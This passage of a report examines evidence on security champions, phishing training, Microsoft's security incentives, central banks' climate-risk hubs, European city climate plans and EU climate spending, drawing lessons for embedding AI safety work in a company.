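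Firms with champions score higher, by 25% on average according to Synopsys, which owned the business at the time. When Black Duck sorts the firms by score, the lowest fifth perform about 22 activities on average and the highest fifth about 73. On one page of its report, more than 80% of the top fifth have a champion scheme, compared with 20% of the bottom fifth, but on the next page the figures are 88% and 38%. Champions are more common among the top firms in both versions, but the gap could be 50 percentage points or more than 60. The report also gives the number of firms with champions as 80 in most places but 76 in a chart caption.

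Champions may not be the reason for the higher scores. Black Duck says it doesn't have enough data to tell cause from effect, although Synopsys wrote in a blog post that the decision to run a champion scheme "has a measurable impact" on scores. Part of the link exists because creating a champion group is one of the 126 activities that count toward the score.

Company size and programme age also explain part of it. In McGraw's data, the 11 highest-scoring firms averaged 10,000 developers and 6.8 years of work on software security, while the 11 lowest-scoring firms averaged 600 developers and 15 months. A large company with an old security programme has had more time to do everything on the list, including appointing champions.

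Following the same firms over time doesn't settle the matter either. Black Duck assessed 49 of its firms at least twice, on average almost three years apart. Between the first and second assessments, the number actively creating or expanding a champion group rose from 13 to 37, and the average score rose by 40%. But the firms were also writing policies, tightening contracts with suppliers and publishing their security process. The champions could have driven these changes, or a new security chief with a larger budget could have introduced both the changes and the champions.

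Weir and colleagues used 12 years of BSIMM data on 211 firms to study the activities that central specialists carry out. The number of activities rose with the combined number of specialists and champions, counted on a logarithmic scale, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation was 0.56 for specialists alone and 0.49 for developers. They write that the combined figure explains 69% of the variation, but a correlation of 0.69 explains only about 48% (0.69² ≈ 0.48). One of the three researchers also maintains BSIMM. The result is still useful because it suggests that counting champions adds information that the size of the specialist team doesn't capture.

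The researchers found that developers' own security work and the work specialists do for them had both increased in recent years. They had expected specialists to do less for developers as developers took on more themselves. They recommend that specialists leave technical questions to the development teams and their champions, and concentrate on standards, training and other matters that cross departments. Champions would then need skills such as penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). This job is much more demanding than the one in the UKHSA standard, whose champions need no expertise, and a company would have to budget accordingly.

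McGraw calls it a myth that a company can train its developers well and do without specialists, and points out that no firm in BSIMM has carried out the activities without a central group. But Weir and colleagues explain that assessors only include firms that already have such a group, so the data can't show how a company without specialists would fare.

The latest edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), covers 111 organisations and reports that short lessons, given when a developer needs them, are replacing courses that lasted several days. In its announcement of the results, Black Duck (2026) counts 29% more organisations that share security expertise through open channels, where any developer can ask a question. General awareness training is growing again after years of decline. Organisations are also extending existing controls to AI-written code, for example by ranking risks to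 decide where they can safely use it. Black Duck sells security products and services, so it benefits when companies decide to do more of what BSIMM lists. The interviews are probably a fair guide to what large, security-minded companies do, but weaker evidence that other companies should do the same.

### Champions inside two companies

Researchers who followed champions more closely found that the schemes worked unevenly. *Security Champions Without Support* (Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues, 2023) examines a large e-commerce company that appointed champions in five development teams. The researchers used OWASP SAMM to measure which security practices each team adopted, and held 15 interviews with champions and developers.

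Adoption varied widely from team to team. The champions differed in their security knowledge and commitment to the role, but they agreed that the company's security experts and managers gave them too little support. Sasse and colleagues conclude that a company has to provide resources and commitment across the whole organisation, not just appoint individuals. Five teams are too few to show how much of the variation came from the champions and how much from the teams' software, deadlines or managers. Like BSIMM, the study measured practices, so it doesn't show whether teams that adopted more of them wrote safer code.

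The Norwegian software company Visma has a much larger scheme. Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects*, surveyed 73 of its champions and conducted 11 interviews. Champions who volunteered and those assigned by managers differed in their motivation and in the tasks they described. Champions had problems with onboarding, communication and training. The survey is good evidence of what champions find difficult, but they are poorly placed to judge how many flaws they miss.

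The two studies agree that support from the centre is important, as the worked example would suggest. A company that appoints champions because it can't afford more specialists may therefore be disappointed. Champions save specialists some routine questions but also bring them problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

*Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) measures vulnerabilities directly, though it doesn't study champions. It examines packages on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code that developers reuse, and compares their security practices with the number of vulnerabilities and the time maintainers took to fix them. Four practices were strongly associated with these outcomes: code review, active maintenance, specifying the exact version of any outside code, and rules that restrict changes to the main copy of the code. A champion could encourage all four, but a central team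 could use a software setting to enforce at least the last one on every project. Better-run projects may adopt such practices more often, so the associations don't prove that the practices reduce vulnerabilities.

### Training everyone to recognise phishing

The effect of staff-wide training is easier to measure for phishing emails, which trick readers into clicking a harmful link, opening a file or giving away a password. Employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a training page to anyone who falls for one. They can count the clicks and withhold the page from some employees to see whether it makes a difference.

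*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a test of phishing training at a company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, more than 14,000 of them each received eight imitation phishing emails. Half of the participants saw a training page if they fell for one. This group clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the half who saw no training page. They also took dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, 27% more often (2,730 times against 2,155).

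Training may have made people more careless by making them feel protected. Among employees who remembered the training page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have believed that the page had saved them from a real attack. The company didn't require anyone to finish the training, so the experiment doesn't show what a compulsory course would have done.

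*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a larger randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Each employee received one imitation phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The researchers divided the employees into five groups of nearly 4,000. Four groups saw different kinds of training if they clicked, and the fifth group saw only an error message.

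This time training helped, but it lowered the failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

The hospital also required an annual security course, but Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked. People who were overdue by months did about as well as those who had finished it within the past 30 days. This comparison would miss any benefit that lasts for years, because everyone in it had been required to take the course. But earlier studies suggest that what people learn from such courses fades within months.

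The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who saw one but did not complete it. The exercise itself seems to have taught something, since employees who completed a plain text page did no better than those who skipped it. Those who completed the exercise may still have been more careful to begin with.

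Lain and Jost (2024) found in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* that the benefit of phishing training comes from the periodic reminder that phishing exists. Employees seldom read the training content because they lack time and doubt its usefulness. The paper concludes that even the most susceptible employees struggle more with attention than with knowledge.

The hospital's small improvement does even less to stop an attacker who emails many employees. Avoiding clicks is often a weakest-link problem, since one stolen password may be enough. If an attacker emails 20 employees and each has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If training cuts each person's chance by 1.7 points, to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 82%.

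The same arithmetic helps the company when employees report suspicious emails. If each of the 20 has a 10% chance of reporting the message, there is an 88% chance that at least one will, and a single report can lead the security team to block the email for everyone. Reporting is close to a best-shot problem, so it can work even when most people do nothing.

Lain and colleagues tested this by adding a reporting button to the company's email program. Staff who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the imitation phishing emails they received, while those who used only specialised software reported under 8%. These rates were high enough to detect campaigns quickly. The researchers estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. In the last five months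 of the study, employees' reports of real phishing emails led to the detection of 252 large campaigns. Reporting did not slow down over the full 15 months.

Staff were right about 68% of the emails they reported. An automatic filter handled most of the reports, which could otherwise have overwhelmed the IT department with false alarms. Employees reported 7,191 emails that weren't part of the experiment, and people had to judge only 689 of them, about 1.5 a day. Like the champions in the worked example, employees only had to flag likely hazards, and the filter saved the specialists' time.

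A central control also worked much better than training: the company put a warning above some of the imitation emails. Employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one. The difference between the two warnings was not significant. These figures probably overstate the warnings' effect somewhat, because the company attached them only to the imitations and some employees may have learned to recognize them as a sign of an exercise.

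These trials are a poor guide to how much the payment engineer would learn from two days on AI agents. Most office workers have heard of phishing, but an engineer who has never heard of prompt injection lacks knowledge as well as attention, and a course can supply the knowledge. The engineer would also spend two days on the subject rather than ten seconds. Still, completing the hospital's annual course barely predicted who would click, so a company has good reason to test what engineers do after training, for example by planting a harmless instruction in a supplier's invoice, and to leave some engineers untrained for comparison.

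### Security in every performance review

Microsoft has tried to change what its employees are willing to do as well as what they know. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called the company's security culture inadequate.

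The following month, Microsoft expanded its Secure Future Initiative, making part of its top executives' pay depend on security goals and placing deputy chief information security officers in its product groups. The deputies work close to the people who build the products, as champions do, but unlike most champions they are senior staff whose main job is security, and they report on progress to the company's leadership. In August 2024 Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review. Employees must now discuss with their managers what they have done for security, which can affect their bonus or promotion.

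An experiment with students gives some support to rewarding security. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass and Pinzger (2026) divided 84 students into 14 programming teams. Some teams could earn bonus points if automated scanners found fewer security problems relative to the amount of code, while the others were graded the same way without the bonus. The teams offered the bonus had significantly fewer problems for the amount of code they wrote (p = 0.034), and they didn't achieve this by padding their programs with extra lines.

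But the same scanners determined the reward and measured the result. A team could improve its score while ignoring problems the scanners can't detect, such as a payment agent with unnecessary permissions. Microsoft's reviews rely on a manager's judgement, which can cover such problems, but a manager can also be satisfied with a list of completed courses, particularly for employees whose work has little to do with security.

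In April 2025 Microsoft reported that it had 14 deputy security chiefs and that 99% of employees had completed its compulsory security courses. Of the 28 objectives in its security initiative, five were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress. These figures are self-reported, and many measure effort. Some relate more directly to risk, such as the share of employee accounts using a phishing-resistant sign-in method, which was about nine in ten. However, a central IT department could have imposed that method without changing employees' performance reviews.

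Three months later, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, on servers that customers ran themselves. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft released a fix in early July, but the attackers found a way around it, and the company had to issue emergency updates. SharePoint is more than twenty years old, so the original flaws may be weak evidence about the effects of a decision made in 2024. The incomplete fix is more relevant, because Microsoft wrote it after making security part of every employee's review. Even so, one failure isn't enough to judge whether the initiative reduced the number of others, and Microsoft changed its reviews for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group.

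## Climate risk in central banks: from specialist hub to routine work

The European Central Bank (ECB) set up a small specialist centre for climate risk and planned from the start to make the centre's work routine. The Bank of England coordinates its climate work through a hub and expects each bank it supervises to make a named manager responsible for climate risk. American regulators dismantled most of their climate arrangements in 2025. The three cases differ too much in law and politics for a direct comparison, but together they provide a longer record than any AI hub yet has.

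### How climate change became a financial risk

In September 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, gave a speech called "Breaking the tragedy of the horizon" at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. He described three ways climate change could cause financial losses. Physical risk is the risk that floods and storms will destroy property. Liability risk is the risk that people who suffer damage will sue the companies they blame. Transition risk is the risk that a rapid move away from fossil fuels will wipe out much of the value of companies that depend on them. Carney's "tragedy" was that most of the harm would arrive later than bankers, politicians and central bankers usually plan for, so they had little reason to act early.

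This description made climate change partly the job of people who knew little about it. A climate scientist can estimate how often a river will flood but doesn't know which bank has lent money to the factory beside it. The bank's loan officer knows about the factory but may never have considered its flood risk.

Central banks were slow to consider climate change outside their work on financial stability. In *Climate, nature and monetary policy*, ECB president Lagarde (2026) recalls that no member of the bank's executive board devoted a speech to climate change and monetary policy until 2018, and that even then the argument was largely hypothetical. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group in which central banks and bank supervisors share methods, began in 2017 with eight members and now has more than 150, from 95 countries.

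The network's best-known product is a set of climate scenarios, which are hypothetical paths for temperatures, carbon prices and the economy. A few specialists do the hardest modelling, so a central bank can use the scenarios to estimate losses on loans and bonds without building its own climate model.

### A centre with a review date

The ECB, which employs several thousand people, opened its climate change centre in early 2021 with about ten staff. EU Reporter's *ECB sets up climate change centre* lists its five workstreams: financial stability and bank supervision, economic analysis and monetary policy, market operations, EU policy and regulation, and the ECB's own sustainability. The centre reported to Lagarde and steered the work, but existing teams of economists and supervisors did most of it. The ECB said it would review the structure after three years because it ultimately wanted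 climate to be part of its routine business.

Those three years ended in early 2024. That January, Lagarde (2024), in *ECB steps up climate work with focus on the green transition*, told the European Parliament by letter that the ECB had completed "a comprehensive review" of its climate actions. As a result, the ECB expanded its climate work under a new plan for 2024 and 2025, which covered the cost of moving to a green economy, the growing physical damage from climate change, and the loss of nature. The letter did not mention the centre, and a review of climate actions may not be the same as the promised structural review. The ECB's decision about the centre is therefore easier to judge from what happened next.

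The ECB kept its Climate Change Centre. Irene Heemskerk was still giving interviews as its head in June 2025. In May 2026 Lagarde said that staff across the bank, "coordinated by our Climate Change Centre", had substantially delivered the ECB's 2021 climate plan. *From recognition to integration* (Hutchinson, 2026), published in the ECB's *Economic Bulletin* in November 2026, covers the bank's progress and the centre's role.

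It is less clear who runs the centre now, or whether its form has changed. One version of the ECB staff profile *Irene Heemskerk* lists her as head of the centre, while another version on the ECB website lists her as a senior adviser in the Counsel to the Executive Board. She may have changed jobs. But the centre was still coordinating climate work more than five years after it opened and more than two years after its review was due.

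The job also grew in 2025, when the ECB extended its climate commitment to the degradation of nature, which brought new subjects such as water scarcity. A company that sets up a temporary AI hub should probably expect the hub's job to grow too, since AI systems will change while it is still teaching other departments about the old ones.

### What the ECB has embedded

In January 2026, the ECB (2026) announced that it had "successfully embedded climate and nature risks into day-to-day processes". An institution could make that claim after minor additions to a few manuals, so a stricter test is whether climate risk now changes the decisions ordinary staff make.

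The ECB's forecasts pass this test, at least in part. The EU plans to extend carbon pricing to buildings and road transport through a scheme called ETS2. The ECB expects this to add about 0.2 percentage points to euro area inflation in 2028, a tenth of its 2% target. However, a competent forecaster would account for any large new charge on fuel, so including this one doesn't require much knowledge of climate.

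Extreme weather is a harder problem because a drought can raise food prices by ruining a harvest but also lower other prices by leaving people with less to spend. ECB researchers estimate that the heatwave in the summer of 2025 added up to 0.7 percentage points to unprocessed food prices after a year. They also find that a region's output is still about 3 percentage points lower four years after a drought or flood. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB integrates climate change into monetary policy strategy* (2026), the ECB has added climate shocks and nature degradation to its regular forecasting models.

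Changing the rules on collateral took much longer. When a commercial bank borrows from the ECB, it pledges assets such as bonds, which the ECB can sell if the bank fails to repay. The ECB lends less than the assets are worth, and the difference is called a haircut. With a 10% haircut, a bank that pledges €100 million of bonds can borrow €90 million.

In July 2022 the ECB announced that it would limit the share of collateral from companies with high carbon emissions. Two years later it dropped the plan, mainly because its climate data weren't detailed enough, as the ECB (2025) explained in a letter. It replaced the plan with a "climate factor", which reduces the value of a company's bonds as collateral according to their exposure to climate-related uncertainty. If the factor took another €4 million off the bonds in the example, the bank could borrow €86 million.

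A&O Shearman's *ECB letter to MEPs on climate risk strategy and potential risks* (2025) gives the second half of 2026 as the starting date, four years after the ECB announced the original limits. The GRC Report's *ECB Expands Climate Risk Framework to Corporate Credit Claims* reports that the ECB will extend the factor from bonds to company loans, but not before the end of 2027. The ECB will update the values every year.

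Applying the climate factor is routine work. Once the ECB has set the values, collateral staff can apply them without knowing how a flood affects a cement company. But the factor affects only banks that borrow against the assets it covers. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in July 2025 that this kind of borrowing had been low for years, although the ECB expected it to increase.

The ECB has gone furthest in supervising banks. It regularly reviews and scores each bank, and the score helps determine how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. In Insurance Journal's *ECB Amends Bank Capital Reviews to Reflect Extreme Weather Risks*, Patrick Amis, a senior ECB supervisor, said climate had already influenced the scores in "a few cases". He wanted supervisors to include it in a more "business-as-usual way". The ECB has also issued binding decisions and fined banks it judged to have poor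 controls for climate risk.

Mondaq's *ECB climate-related enforcement* advises banks to track the ECB's deadlines, document their efforts to meet them, and consider early whether to challenge a decision. Banks would have little need for this legal advice if meeting the ECB's expectations were voluntary. The centre did not need the power to fine anyone because it could help supervisors understand the risk, and they already had the authority to act on it.

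Campaigners who want the ECB to do more also see a difference between its departments. The Veblen Institute's *Stability through sustainability* credits the ECB with major progress in supervision but calls the effects on monetary policy "limited". One of the ECB's main measures in monetary policy was to favour companies with better climate performance when it bought corporate bonds, which no longer affected purchases once the ECB stopped buying. Supervisors could add climate risk to a regular review, while the bond measure depended on a programme that was always likely to end.

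### The Bank of England's hub and the firms it supervises

The Bank of England also uses a hub-and-spoke model. A central climate team coordinates the work, while supervisors, economists and the staff who run the Bank's lending deal with climate in their own fields. The senior people in charge also have other jobs. James Talbot, the executive sponsor for climate change, runs the international directorate. Sarah John, the chief operating officer, is responsible for climate risks to the Bank's buildings and banknote production.

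In 2019 the Bank's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), set out how it expected banks and insurers to manage climate risk. Each firm had to make a named senior manager responsible for that risk. This counters diffusion of responsibility, because the regulator knows whom to ask if the work isn't done. The manager still depends on colleagues who can recognise climate risk in a loan or an insurance policy.

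The PRA replaced these expectations in December 2025, after firms asked for clearer guidance. It kept the requirement for a named manager and explained in more detail how firms should use climate scenarios. It expects less work from firms that face less climate risk. A forum that the Bank runs with the UK's financial conduct regulator also publishes case studies and a scenario tool, so a small insurer can start from other firms' work.

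Seven years of effort have produced modest results. In its yearly climate disclosure, the Bank of England (2026) reports that some firms manage climate risk better than before, but that progress has been "uneven" and more work is needed before all firms meet its expectations. Firms may fall short partly because the PRA has just made those expectations more detailed. Still, many lack the necessary skill even though firms have had a formal duty, an accountable manager and free guidance for years. An AI rule that only requires companies to name someone responsible could easily have the same result.

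The Bank has been more thorough with its own lending. Home mortgages make up £420 billion, or 60%, of the collateral that banks have placed with it. Since 2024 the Bank has lent less against mortgages in areas with a high risk of flooding and against mortgages on homes with poor energy ratings. A jump in energy prices could leave the owners of poorly rated homes unable to pay their mortgages. In 2025 the Bank began to account for the risk of subsidence too. It has also begun to use climate scenarios in the credit ratings that determine how much risk it will take with a bank or a foreign government.

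These changes affect decisions that are not usually considered climate work. Staff who value pools of mortgages now apply a larger haircut to houses on flood plains, even if they have never met the climate team.

Yet the Bank has also cut its climate work, and former staff have criticised the cuts. The Bank maintains that it is still making progress, and John writes that over the past year it has "further integrated climate considerations across our functions". Both accounts could be accurate. A hub can shrink because it has taught other departments to do the work or because its leaders have lost interest.

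The Bank introduced several of the new collateral rules and credit ratings in 2025 and 2026, which is evidence that it has not simply abandoned climate work. The cuts are still a concern because the firms it supervises have made uneven progress. Someone has to judge whether a bank's scenario analysis is any good, and a supervisor who handles climate alongside a dozen other risks may only be able to check that the analysis exists.

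### A flawed study in a shared model

Specialists can also be needed after a method has become routine. The climate network's scenarios estimate how warming affects the economy using a damage function, a formula that converts a rise in global temperature into a loss of national income. For its fifth set of scenarios, the network took the formula from a peer-reviewed 2024 study by Kotz and colleagues that estimated much larger losses than earlier work.

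The study was retracted after other researchers criticised its methods. By then the Bank of England had used the scenarios in its 2025 disclosure. For 2026 it replaced the formula with a range of alternatives from other research. In a scenario where governments keep their current climate policies, most of the alternatives produced smaller losses on the Bank's government bonds than the old formula had. The most pessimistic produced losses about as large.

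The mistake had less effect on the Bank's worst result. Its largest estimated loss, nearly 9% on the British government bonds it bought to support the economy, comes from a scenario in which countries cut emissions to net zero by 2050. In that scenario, high carbon prices push up inflation and interest rates rise in response, while physical damage plays only a small part.

A shared model helps central banks that could never build their own, but its mistakes affect every user. Training more people to run the scenarios would not have revealed the problem, because they would all have used the same formula. The Bank needed a few people who understood the research well enough to replace that formula. A company whose departments all rely on one AI safety test would need the same kind of expertise, even after running the test had become routine.

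### The American withdrawal

The US Federal Reserve left the climate network in January 2025 and also dissolved its internal climate committees. In October, the Fed and the two other main federal bank regulators withdrew climate principles they had issued two years earlier for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. In the principles, the regulators had asked these banks to consider climate in their governance, planning and risk management.

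The regulators argued that separate principles were unnecessary because their general standards already require banks to manage all material risks. In principle, this resembles the ECB's goal. If climate risk is an ordinary financial risk, banks should manage it like any other, and a separate set of principles may mostly add paperwork. American lenders also had to require flood insurance on many mortgages in high-risk areas decades before the Fed had a climate committee.

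A general standard works only if someone notices when a bank has left out a material risk. Suppose a bank has lent heavily to homeowners on a coast where insurers are beginning to stop offering coverage. Uninsured homes make poor security for a loan, so an examiner could object under the general standards, but only if they connect the loss of insurance to credit risk. Otherwise, they will see borrowers with good incomes who have never missed a payment.

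Mainstreaming would therefore have meant moving the committees' knowledge into the teams that examine banks. The Fed's then chair, Jerome Powell, gave little sign of this in 2025 when he said that climate wasn't "something that we are spending a lot of time and energy on". The Fed left the network and dropped its committees and principles, all within a year. This looks much more like abolition than mainstreaming, although some examiners may still raise flood or wildfire losses without calling them climate risk.

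The 2024 revision of the Basel Core Principles, the global minimum standards for supervising banks, also refers explicitly to climate, as Frank Elderson of the ECB pointed out in an October 2025 speech. Including climate in a general standard keeps it within ordinary supervision and makes it harder for examiners to forget.

In a 2024 survey of 33 central banks, only four had a climate unit, but the lack of a unit does not show that a bank abolished one. Some of the other 29 may have spread the work across their departments so well that they didn't need a unit. Others may have had one enthusiastic economist working on climate risk, or nobody. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would have to ask who does the work and which decisions have changed as a result.

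The legal basis also affects how easily new leaders can reverse course. American regulators created the committees and principles themselves and could remove them without a vote in Congress. The EU treaties require the ECB to take environmental protection into account in its policies. The Bank of England is in between. The law requires its main committees to support the government's economic policy as a secondary aim, but the finance minister sets out that policy in letters that can change from year to year.

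### The case that climate exceeds the mandate

Some critics would welcome abolition. *Central Banks Double Down on Climate Regulation Despite Collapse of Green Finance* (2026), published on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That?, calls for central banks to return to "their proper, limited mandates" of low inflation and sound financial conditions. The source is partisan, but people who fully accept climate science can share its concern about mandates. Powell argued in 2023 that the Fed should not use its powers to promote a greener economy unless Congress told it to.

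Central bankers are unelected, and governments give them independence to pursue a few narrow goals. If they raise a lawful business's borrowing costs because of its emissions, they are choosing who should bear the cost of climate policy. In a democracy, that choice normally belongs to parliament. A central bank that takes on contested causes may also find it harder to defend its independence when it has to raise interest rates.

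The Bank of England estimates that in a severe scenario for the transition to a green economy, the banks that borrow from it would lose capital equal to about 2% of their risk-weighted assets. It calls this loss material but smaller than the losses in its regular stress tests. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that climate risk deserves some of a risk department's attention but not its own programme. The Bank would answer that the scenarios leave out tipping points and simultaneous disasters, so the real losses could be larger.

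Central banks reply that their mandates require them to deal with anything that threatens prices or the financial system. The Bank of England, in a text reprinted in World Commerce Review (2026), acknowledges that mandates differ between countries but says climate matters for the primary objectives Parliament has given it. Heemskerk makes a similar argument for the ECB, which regards climate as a risk for banks to manage "regardless of any political wind".

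The mandate objection is stronger against some measures than others. The Bank lends less against a house on a flood plain because the house may lose value, as any prudent lender would. It has also decided to reject bonds from companies that earn revenue from mining coal for power stations, citing consistency with an earlier bond-buying scheme. Corporate bonds make up less than 1% of its collateral, so this exclusion can do little to protect the Bank and is easier to mistake for climate policy.

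Letting ordinary departments handle climate risk has a practical advantage. A collateral team that has to justify every haircut as protection against loss is less likely to drift into climate policy than a climate centre that has to show progress on climate. But a team with no specialists may not spot the potential loss in the first place.

### More activity or lower risk

Central banks publish a lot about their climate work, and most of it measures activity. The table gives some of the more impressive figures and one that is less flattering.

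| Measure | Change | What limits it as evidence of lower financial risk |
|---|---|---|
| ECB's score for financial policy in a campaigners' scorecard | 15 out of 50 in 2021, 44 in 2024 | The scorecard rates policies, not losses |
| Emissions linked to the ECB's bond holdings | Fell in 2025 | Most of the fall came from holding fewer bonds |
| Carbon intensity of the Bank of England's British government bonds | Down 9% in a year | It follows the whole British economy |
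| Emissions from the Bank of England's own operations | Down 43% since 2015/16 | They come from buildings, banknotes and travel, not loans |
| Capital that banks borrowing from the Bank of England would lose in a severe scenario | Up from 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points in a year | It is a model's estimate, and different banks borrow each year |

The scorecard has the same weakness as BSIMM scores. The ECB got high marks for supervision but scored only 87 out of 130 overall in 2024. That still placed it fourth out of 20, and the New Economics Foundation's *As Europe burns can the ECB turn words into action on green* (2025) called its policies "among the best of a bad bunch".

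Lower portfolio emissions can be just as misleading. Carbon Pulse's *ECB climate report shows lower portfolio emissions, higher share of green bonds* (2026) attributes most of the latest fall in the ECB's portfolio emissions to bonds that matured without replacement, rather than to companies and governments polluting less. A steelmaker doesn't pollute less just because another investor holds its debt instead of the ECB.

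The Brussels Times' *ECB climate progress slows as green shift targets hit structural limits* (2026) reports that green bonds made up 33% of the ECB's own funds portfolio at the end of 2025, worth €7.6 billion. A green bond pays for an environmental project, but investors usually depend on the issuing company or government for repayment, as they do with an ordinary bond. Buying more green bonds may therefore help the environment without making the portfolio safer.

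The evidence about commercial banks bears a little more directly on the risk itself. ESG Today's *ECB Says Banks are Getting Better at Managing Climate, Nature Risks* describes a large increase in banks' use of advanced methods to identify and monitor these risks, although Elderson said that banks still don't apply them to all their exposures. Better methods are a useful step because a bank has to know which of its borrowers could be flooded before it can protect itself, but it could know this and still make the same loans at the same price.

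The last row of the table comes nearest to measuring what central banks want to reduce, and it rose from 1.7 to 2.0 points. This doesn't mean that supervision failed, because the mix of banks that borrow from the Bank of England changed during the year and the estimate depends on cautious assumptions. A better test would compare mortgages granted before and after banks began to consider flood risk, in places with similar risks, and count how many borrowers in each group defaulted after the next flood. Central banks would need years of loan records, and they would have to start before every bank had changed its lending.

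## How a concern is diluted when everyone shares it

Central banks had some advantages when they spread attention to climate risk among their staff. They employ many economists, they have power over the banks they supervise, and bad loans eventually cause recorded losses. City governments, development agencies and EU budget officials had fewer of these advantages when they spread other concerns. Evaluators and auditors often found that the policies were still official but had changed little of what people did.

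Dilution is harder to see than abolition because it leaves the policy, the training and the job titles in place. When American regulators withdrew their climate principles, by contrast, anyone could see that the principles were gone.

### Signs of dilution

Each kind of dilution has its own sign.

| What is lost | What an observer would see | Example in the payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | People with the duty miss hazards that a specialist finds in the same cases | Trained engineers approve a test invoice with an instruction planted in it |
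| Effort | Hours spent on the concern fall whenever the main job gets busy | Champions record no safety work in the month before a launch |
| Accountability | Managers name different people, or nobody, when someone asks whose job it was to prevent a failure | Finance and engineering each thought the other had set the payment limit |
| Meaning | The amount of work with the label grows, but what people do stays the same | Projects that began before the safety policy reappear in the safety budget |

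A company needs to know how a concern has been diluted, because the remedies differ. More training won't help a champion who knows what to look for but lacks the time or support to do it, a problem security champions have also had. Extra time won't help much if two departments each believe the other is responsible.

Loss of meaning is the hardest to notice from inside because it makes the figures look better. Suppose the company promises to spend 10% of its software budget on AI safety, and the accounts department counts a new login system and the yearly server upgrade toward this. The company then meets its target without checking any more agents than before.

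### Climate plans in 885 cities

The closest thing to a direct comparison of spreading and concentrating a concern comes from local government. *Dedicated versus mainstreaming approaches in local climate plans in Europe* (Reckien, Salvia and colleagues, 2019) examined 885 cities in the 28 countries then in the EU. In 2016 and 2017, researchers fluent in the local languages searched for each city's plans to cut greenhouse gas emissions (mitigation) and to cope with a warmer climate (adaptation).

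A dedicated plan deals only with climate. Reckien and colleagues counted a plan as mainstreamed if a city had put its climate goals into a broader strategy, such as a master plan, or into a plan for one sector, such as flood protection or energy.

| | Mitigation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with any plan | 664 (75%) | 321 (36%) |
| Dedicated climate plan | 587 | 229 |
| Climate goals only in a broader strategy | 44 | 47 |
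| Climate goals only in a sector plan | 33 | 45 |
| Mainstreamed share of all plans | 12% | 29% |

The number of cities with mainstreamed plans is nearly the same for mitigation (77) and adaptation (92). Mainstreamed plans make up a much larger share of adaptation plans mainly because far fewer cities had written a dedicated adaptation plan. Reckien and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that cities see adaptation as a more local problem that touches many departments.

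The search method also misses some mainstreaming. The researchers looked for a dedicated plan first and stopped if they found one, so they counted a city with both a climate plan and a climate-conscious flood plan only as having a dedicated plan. The 12% and 29% are therefore the shares of planning cities that had only a mainstreamed plan.

City size makes the two groups hard to compare. Reckien, Salvia and colleagues (2018) found in *How are cities planning to respond to climate change* that about 80% of the cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants had a comprehensive stand-alone climate plan. A large city can pay for a climate office, while a small one may have a single engineer who adds a page about climate to the flood plan. If the small city later suffers more flood damage, the reason could be its budget rather than its type of plan.

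National law matters too, because some cities didn't choose their approach. Cities in Denmark, France, Slovakia and the UK, which had national climate legislation, were nearly twice as likely as cities elsewhere to have a mitigation plan and about five times as likely to have an adaptation plan. A national programme handles flood protection in the Netherlands, so Dutch cities had little reason to include adaptation in their own plans.

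A legal duty to write a dedicated plan doesn't guarantee a useful one. French law required local adaptation plans, but only about 55% of the French cities had one, and some of those plans covered adaptation so thinly that the researchers doubted whether to count them. Every Czech city on a river had a flood plan, as EU law requires, but the plans didn't account for climate change.

Reckien and colleagues recommend a "dual track", in which a city writes a dedicated climate plan and also puts climate goals into its other plans, either at the same time or afterwards. Their data can't show that this works, because they counted plans and didn't measure emissions or flood damage. They base the recommendation partly on smaller studies by other researchers. In American municipalities, narrow climate plans involved more planning agencies and land-use policies than broad sustainability plans. Research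 on Dutch cities suggested that a dedicated approach brings clear goals and money, while mainstreaming depends on enthusiastic individuals who have to work around existing structures. In Norway, cities that integrated climate across departments made policy more slowly, but their policies were perhaps more robust.

### What the EU counted as climate spending

The EU promised to spend at least 20% of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action. It counted the climate-related part of farm subsidies, railways, research and many other programmes towards this target, instead of putting all the money into a climate fund. In 2021 the European Commission reported that the EU had met the target with €216 billion, or 20.1% of the budget.

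To get this figure, the Commission gave each type of spending a coefficient of 0%, 40% or 100%, depending on how much it expected the spending to help the climate. A €10 million project with a 40% coefficient counted as €4 million of climate spending.

In *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022), the European Court of Auditors reassessed the main programmes and estimated that the Commission had overstated climate spending by at least €72 billion. That leaves about €144 billion, or 13% of the budget. The auditors describe their figures as indicative because they used the same three coefficients as the Commission and had limited data.

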